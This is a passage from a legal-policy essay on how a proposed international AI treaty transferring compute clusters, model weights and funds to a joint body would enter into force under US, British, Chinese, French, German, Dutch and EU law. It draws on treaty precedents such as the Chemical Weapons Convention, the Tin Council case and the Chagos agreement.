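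The Senate closed the gap with its own conditions. Before the British treaty took effect, the President had to certify, among other things, that the new export regulations were published, that port officials could check exporters against a State Department database, and that Britain had changed its own rules. The State Department's *Announcement of Entry into Force of the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2012) gives the treaty's effective date as 13 April 2012, eighteen months after the Act. The treaty with Australia followed on 16 May 2013, according to the Australian Department of Defence.

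An AI treaty could write the safeguard into its text:

> This Treaty shall enter into force thirty days after each Party has notified the Depositary that it has the legislation and first-year funds needed to carry out this Article.

If the treaty had many members, one slow legislature could delay them all. To avoid this, the negotiators could let the treaty take effect among the governments that had passed their laws once those governments controlled an agreed share of the promised compute. Others could join as they passed theirs. Governments that transferred their assets early would support the project without the rest for a while, so they might want a deadline for the others to join.

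Such a clause protects the United States only against defaulting at the start, because Congress could still repeal the statute or refuse a later contribution. For limb C, the treaty could make payments "subject to the availability of appropriated funds", a common phrase in American agreements. The United States would then not breach the treaty if Congress voted no money, but the joint body could not rely on its budget.

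### The model clause from signature to delivery

The timetable below assumes the single act, a treaty with the safeguard clause, and a Congress that wants the agreement to succeed. The months are estimates. The Commerce Department took about fourteen months to put regulations into effect after the 1998 chemical weapons Act, and the British defence trade treaty took almost five years from signature to entry into force.

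| Months from signature | Step |
|---|---|
| −6 to 0 | Negotiators show congressional committees the draft treaty and bill |
| 0 | The President signs the agreement, subject to approval, and sends Congress the bill |
| 12 | Congress passes the act with first-year money; the ban on moving or deleting listed assets begins |
| 12 to 26 | Agencies write rules, list the private assets and estimate their value |
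| 27 | The United States notifies the other parties that it is ready |
| 28 | The treaty enters into force, if the other parties are ready too |
| 29 | The Energy Department conveys its clusters; the Treasury makes the first payment |
| 30 to 36 | The government deposits compensation and takes the private weights and clusters |
| From 40 | The Council sets its first additional quota |

Limb A, the transfer of machines, could be carried out first because the government already owns them. On the delivery date, the Secretary of Energy would transfer ownership of the Lux supercomputer, subject to the rights of AMD and paying users. The machine could stay at Oak Ridge under an agreement with the laboratory. Limb C, the financial contributions, would need only a payment order at this stage, though the second contribution would depend on the next year's budget.

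Limb B would take longest. The government would deposit its estimate of the compensation owed to each developer, cloud company and lender, then take title. A developer that thought the deposit too low could sue for more without delaying the transfer. Copying weights might take hours once everyone had agreed on a secure site, but moving thousands of chips could interrupt services that businesses depend on. Congress might prefer to leave the clusters in place and let the joint body own them and pay the existing operators to run them.

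When the Council adopted its first quota under limb D, the Secretary of State would check it against the ceiling, notify Congress and wait 15 days before accepting it. The Energy Department could not take chips from companies to meet the quota unless the act extended the acquisition power to later quotas.

The agencies could save several months by skipping public comment on their rules. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this for foreign affairs functions, but companies would probably challenge it for rules that take their property. Even on a faster schedule, a list of assets drawn up at signature would be badly out of date by delivery, because Lux would be ageing and developers would have replaced the listed models several times. The implementing act should therefore require each developer to deliver the weights of whichever model is its most capable on the delivery date, and let the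 Secretary of Energy substitute a newer cluster of at least equal capacity for any machine on the list.

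## How would the same promise take effect in other countries?

The American timetable works only if the other parties are ready at about the same time, and each has its own rules on how treaties take effect. In a monist system, a ratified treaty is part of domestic law, so courts can apply it without a statute. In a dualist system, a treaty changes people's rights only after the legislature has enacted its terms.

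Real legal systems mix monism and dualism. In the Netherlands, the textbook monist country, a judge still cannot apply a promise that is too vague to work as a rule, or spend money that parliament has not approved. British ministers keep many treaties without a statute, even though Britain is the textbook dualist country, because keeping them changes nobody's legal rights.

Whether parliament must approve a treaty is a separate matter. In PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, Emily Thornberry and Lord Goldsmith, who chair the Foreign Affairs and International Agreements committees, call Britain an outlier and cite evidence that the constitutions of 148 countries require parliamentary approval of some or all treaties.

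### United Kingdom

British ministers could ratify the model clause without a vote in its favour. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, they must lay the treaty before Parliament and wait 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers can give their reasons and wait another 21 sitting days, but the Commons can block ratification again with another vote. The House of Lords can object but cannot block ratification. In an exceptional case, a minister may skip the procedure unless either house has already voted against the treaty. Thornberry and Goldsmith write that the Commons has never used its power to block a treaty, and they find this unsurprising because the government controls parliamentary time.

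Ratification would not change British law. The leading authority is the House of Lords' *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), better known as the Tin Council case. The International Tin Council, which 23 states and the European Economic Community had set up by treaty, traded tin from London to steady the price. In October 1985 it announced that it could not meet its obligations. Banks and metal brokers owed many millions of pounds sued the member states, arguing that international law made those states liable for the council's debts.

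The Tin Council's creditors lost. Lord Templeman said that British judges "have no power to grant specific performance of a treaty", whoever asks for it. The only British law on the matter was a 1972 order giving the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate". That made the Council a separate legal person, so it alone owed the money.

Under this ruling, the joint body could not sue in London for undelivered chips under the treaty, however exact the wording. It would also need an order like the one of 1972 to be sure it could legally own a British cluster or sign an electricity contract, and both houses of Parliament must approve such an order in draft. Its suppliers might then want guarantees from the member governments, because the tin brokers' claims against member states failed.

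The UK Supreme Court explained the reason for the rule in the *Miller* case of 2017. Ministers had planned to give notice of Britain's withdrawal from the European Union (EU) under the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown still holds without a statute. The justices held by eight votes to three that ministers needed an Act of Parliament, as Fairclough (2017) reports in *New Judgment*. Ministers may make and unmake treaties only because treaties do not alter domestic law; otherwise, ministers could legislate without Parliament. Dualism therefore exists, the majority wrote, "to protect Parliament not ministers". Leaving the EU would alter domestic law and remove rights that people already had, because a 1972 Act had made EU law a source of British law.

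For limb A, ministers could probably hand over machines the Crown owns, since the government can generally deal with its property as other owners can. This would not change anyone's rights. The power would not cover a machine that belongs to a university. A minister's instruction, rather than the treaty, would oblige the responsible official to act. Limb C would need money voted by Parliament.

Limb B would reach Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and would certainly need an Act of Parliament. Lord Oliver said in the Tin Council case that the treaty power does not extend to "depriving individuals of rights". The Crown still has a power to destroy property in wartime, but that power would not allow a minister to copy a company's weights in peacetime.

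The 2010 Act leaves a gap for limb D because its definition of "treaty" excludes most decisions made under a treaty. A new compute quota would go before Parliament only if it amended the treaty, and it would bind people in Britain only if Parliament had provided for that in advance. The 1972 Act on EU law made this kind of provision. The court called it a "conduit pipe" through which later European rules entered British law without a new statute each time. The majority described the arrangement as unprecedented and noted that Parliament could always repeal it, but it is still the most complete British model for limb D.

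Parliament usually legislates before a treaty binds Britain, as it did with the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*. The Act became law on 3 April 1996, and the OPCW's page on the United Kingdom dates ratification to 13 May. A minister who reasonably believes that an object is a chemical weapon can have it seized, with a warrant if the occupier does not consent, and can have it destroyed after giving the owner a chance to object. A person with an interest in the object can claim compensation only if the minister failed to serve notice. The rule is this strict because the Act is aimed at unlawful weapons, so a law-abiding AI company would expect far better terms.

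For inspections, the Act incorporates the treaty's own text. When a minister authorises an inspection, international inspectors gain the rights of access and entry set out in the convention's verification annex. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows that the system is in routine use, with about 350 organisations supplying information each year and five inspections in 2025.

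A current dispute over territory is closer to limb A. On 22 May 2025, Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty over the Chagos Islands, which include the British–American military base on Diego Garcia. Parliament's 21 days of scrutiny ended on 3 July, and neither house stopped the treaty. But the government had said it could not ratify until Parliament passed primary and secondary legislation and the United States agreed to update a 1966 agreement on the base. President Trump turned against the deal in January 2026. In April, according to Hansard's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026), the minister Stephen Doughty told the Commons that the bill could not pass before the session ended.

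On 4 November, the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed only to work on a shared plan by the end of the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Scrutiny of the treaty had taken six weeks, but the legislation was still not in place eighteen months after signature. The government had a majority, so Parliament did not cause the delay. The defence secretary said that Britain "can't go ahead without American support", according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). A transfer of AI chips could stall for a similar reason if the country where they were made controls their export.

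### China

China's constitution has rules on who makes treaties but none on their general rank in domestic law. The State Council, the central government, negotiates and concludes them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify the important ones. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, these include political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese statutes. The model clause would qualify as important on either ground.

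China's constitution has no provision on the domestic effect of treaties, so a treaty's effect depends on its subject. Some statutes, such as the Civil Procedure Law, require courts to follow a treaty where it differs from the statute, except for provisions on which China has made a reservation. Chinese judges therefore apply some commercial treaties directly. No comparable general rule covers security treaties or promises to transfer state property. Many Chinese scholars infer that a treaty ratified by the Standing Committee has the same rank as the statutes that committee passes. This is plausible, but the constitution does not settle it.

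The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 did not settle the question either. Article 30 commits the state to performing its treaties in good faith and forbids treaties that contravene the constitution. Article 31 says the state takes "appropriate measures" to implement and apply treaties, and that their application must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. An official in charge of a state cluster would probably wait for one of those measures before delivering anything. Beijing could also cite the ban on harming China's interests as a domestic legal ground for refusing a quota under limb D, although this would be no defence against the other parties under international law.

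China carried out the chemical weapons treaty mainly through government regulations. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of its own government's compliance, cites 1995 regulations on controlled chemicals and a 1996 list of those chemicals, both issued before China ratified the treaty on 25 April 1997. Detailed rules followed that year. The criminal law was not amended to expressly cover making, storing or using toxic substances to endanger public safety until December 2001, and the amendment's stated purpose was to fight terrorism. By March 2025, China had received 710 international inspections.

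Limb B would need a statute, not just regulations, to take the weights of a private developer such as DeepSeek, because China's Legislation Law reserves crimes, taxes and the expropriation of privately owned property for statutes. That might be a small obstacle in practice, since the Standing Committee can ratify a treaty and pass a statute at the same session. An American president may need two thirds of the Senate for the treaty and both houses for the statute. For limb A, the treaty would have to specify whether the large data centres run by China's state-owned telecoms companies are clusters that the "government owns".

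### France, Germany and the Netherlands

Article 53 of the French constitution requires a statute before the President can ratify certain treaties, including those that concern international organisations or commit state funds. The model clause does both. Once France has ratified and published a treaty, Article 55 ranks it above statutes, even later ones, provided the other party applies it too.

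Despite that high rank, individuals cannot enforce every clause. In a 2012 case brought by the migrants' rights group GISTI, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, set out when a person can rely on a treaty provision. The provision must do more than govern relations between states, and it must be able to affect individuals without any further measure. The case concerned a labour convention under which each member "undertakes" to treat lawful immigrants no less favourably than its own nationals, including in housing. The same verb had helped to defeat Medellín's claim four years earlier, but the French judges applied the provision and annulled part of a government decree. They held that a provision can have direct effect even if it is addressed to states.

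Limb A would be a harder case in France because it concerns only what a state owes to an international body. If an annex listed the machines, a French official would have good reason to treat delivery as a legal duty, but a private litigant would probably fail the first part of the test. For limb B, French law requires the state to pay compensation before it takes property, and under Article 34 of the constitution, the rules on nationalising companies must be set by statute.

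In **Germany**, a treaty that governs political relations or concerns a subject of federal legislation must be approved by a federal statute under Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, the country's constitution. That statute also gives the treaty domestic force, with the rank of an ordinary federal law. In 2015, the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed in a case about a tax treaty with Turkey that a later statute can override a treaty, much as in the United States.

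Courts then ask whether a provision is definite enough to apply without further rules. A clause transferring a listed machine might be definite enough. But the federal budget code generally forbids the government to dispose of its property below full value unless the budget allows an exception. The statute approving the treaty has the same rank as the code, so the Bundestag, the elected chamber, could write an exception into that statute.

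Limb B would be harder to deal with. Article 14(3) permits expropriation only under a law that itself sets the kind and amount of compensation. A short act approving the treaty would not do that, so any seizure that relied on it alone would be unconstitutional. For limb D, Article 24 lets the federation transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation by statute, so the Bundestag could accept later quotas in advance if the limits were clear.

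In the Netherlands, Article 91 of the constitution generally requires parliament's approval before a treaty binds the country, though parliament can approve tacitly by letting a deadline pass. Under Article 93, treaty provisions that can bind everyone because of their contents become binding once published. Article 94 bars courts from applying a statute that conflicts with such a provision.

The Dutch Supreme Court read those words generously in 2014. A World Health Organization convention obliges each party to adopt "effective" measures against tobacco smoke in indoor public places. The Dutch government had exempted small bars without staff from its smoking ban, and an anti-smoking group sued. The court held that the provision was precise enough to apply, even though the convention left governments some choice of measures, and that the exemption was unlawful. In the same year, an American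 court refused to enforce a promise of "appropriate measures" to protect witnesses. The decisions differ partly because the wording differs, but also because Dutch judges ask whether the required result is clear enough to apply in the case at hand, not whether the negotiators meant judges to apply it.

Articles 93 and 94 also cover decisions of international institutions, which makes the Netherlands the most favourable of these countries for limb D. If the joint body's Council ordered the delivery of 500 named chips on a fixed date, the body's lawyers could argue that the order became Dutch law once published. A strong counterargument is that an order addressed to one government does not bind "everyone". The Dutch government would still need a budget vote for limb C and, in practice, a statute on procedure and compensation before it took anything from a company.

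The chemical weapons treaty shows that countries that admit treaties directly into domestic law still need statutes. Germany passed an implementing act in August 1994 and the Netherlands in June 1995, each in the month it ratified. France ratified on 2 March 1995, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chemical & Biological Weapons Memberships* (2024), but passed its main implementing act only in June 1998, more than a year after the convention took effect. Article 55 of the French constitution had not supplied the inspection procedures and penalties that the convention required.

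### European Union

The EU can make treaties itself, and Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes them binding on its institutions and member states. Under the test that the EU's Court of Justice stated in *Demirel* (1987), a provision of such a treaty has direct effect, meaning that people can rely on it in court, if it contains a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on any later measure. The Court also considers the nature and purpose of the whole agreement, and on that ground it has generally refused to let litigants rely on World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

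The same test covers decisions of bodies created by a treaty. In *Sevince* (1990), a Turkish worker in the Netherlands relied on decisions of a joint council set up under an agreement with Turkey. The Court of Justice held that the decisions were part of European law and could have direct effect. In 2006, the D.C. Circuit took nearly the opposite view of the methyl bromide decisions. A precise quota under limb D would therefore be more likely to take effect without a statute under European law than under US law. However, *Sevince* concerned workers' rights, and a promise between governments to transfer computers gives individuals no rights.

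It is less clear who could promise to transfer the computers. The EU's largest machines belong to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a separate legal body that the European Commission and the participating countries control jointly. It owns JUPITER, a supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips at a research centre in Jülich, in western Germany. The EU and German ministries each paid half the cost, and each side's share of the computing time is based on what it paid.

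Neither Germany nor the EU could safely pledge the whole machine alone. Germany does not own it. The EU could conclude the treaty through the Council of the EU, where the member governments vote, and would probably need the European Parliament's consent because of the treaty's cost and the new institutions it would create. But a EuroHPC regulation governs how the joint undertaking may use and dispose of its machines, so the Council would be wise to amend it first. The German funders and the Jülich centre would also have to give up their rights in the machine. Promising only the EU's share of computing time would be much simpler.

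For limb B, the EU would depend on its member states. Article 345 of the same treaty leaves each country's system of property ownership intact, so France rather than the EU would have to acquire the assets of a developer such as Mistral. The EU and its member states would therefore probably sign together, in a "mixed agreement", and every member state would have to ratify it. Belgium acknowledged a similar division when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declaring that it would implement the convention in line with its European obligations, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

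### Ready at different times

The table assumes that the treaty lists each public machine with a delivery date.

| Party | Who approves the clause | Would it bind officials at once? | What would still need legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministers, unless the Commons keeps voting against | No, though ministers could order delivery of Crown machines | Limb B, money, later quotas and the joint body's legal capacity |
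| China | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Unclear; officials would probably wait for orders or regulations | Limb B and any new crimes or taxes; the budget must cover limb C |
| France | Parliament, by statute | Probably for limb A | Limb B, the annual budget and penalties |
| Germany | Parliament, by federal statute | Probably for limb A, if the statute permits a free transfer | Limb B with compensation terms, the annual budget and penalties |
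| Netherlands | Parliament, sometimes tacitly | Probably for limb A; arguably for an exact quota under limb D | Limb B, the annual budget and penalties |
| European Union | Council of the EU, probably with the European Parliament's consent, and often every member state | Yes for EU institutions, but they do not own the main machines outright | Changes to the EuroHPC regulation; national laws for limb B |

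Even if all these governments signed on the same day, some would be able to carry out the promise months or years before others. The chemical weapons treaty had this problem on a smaller scale. In 1998, inspectors made five visits to British sites handling the convention's second and third categories of chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. They did not inspect an American commercial plant until 2000. British companies lost little by being inspected two years before their American competitors, because an inspected factory keeps working. But a country that handed over its chips two years early would lose two years' use of them, and if it handed over a copy of its model weights, it could not take that copy back.

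Domestic law would give uneven protection to a country that transferred its assets before the others did. In France, Article 55 makes a treaty's rank above statutes conditional on reciprocity, so the clause could lose that rank if another party did not apply it. Since 2010 the Conseil d'État has checked that condition itself instead of deferring to the foreign minister. The Court of Justice has ruled both ways on reciprocity. In *Kupferberg* (1982), it held that European courts could apply a trade agreement directly even if the other side's courts did not. In *Portugal v Council* (1999), it declined to review European measures against WTO rules, partly because Europe's main trading partners did not let their own courts do so and European negotiators would have lost room for manoeuvre. A pooled AI project looks more like the second case, since each party gives up its assets only because the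 others do.

Under international law, a party specially affected by a serious breach can respond by suspending the treaty between itself and the state that broke it (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 60). Suspension would stop further deliveries but would not recover earlier ones.

A treaty can prevent most of this by not entering into force until every party has passed the necessary legislation, though this risks a long delay. The Chagos treaty, for example, takes effect only when both governments confirm that their internal procedures are complete. Britain has therefore not broken the treaty by keeping the islands, but Mauritius has received nothing under it and has warned that it may go to court.

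Even if every party has the necessary laws in place, their courts would treat a default differently. A Dutch judge might enforce an overdue delivery that a British judge would have no power to consider. Negotiators could reduce the harm from a default by splitting the transfer into matched instalments, each due only when the joint body certifies that the other parties have delivered the previous one. Clusters should go first and weights last, because a government can reclaim a machine on its own soil if the exchange breaks down.
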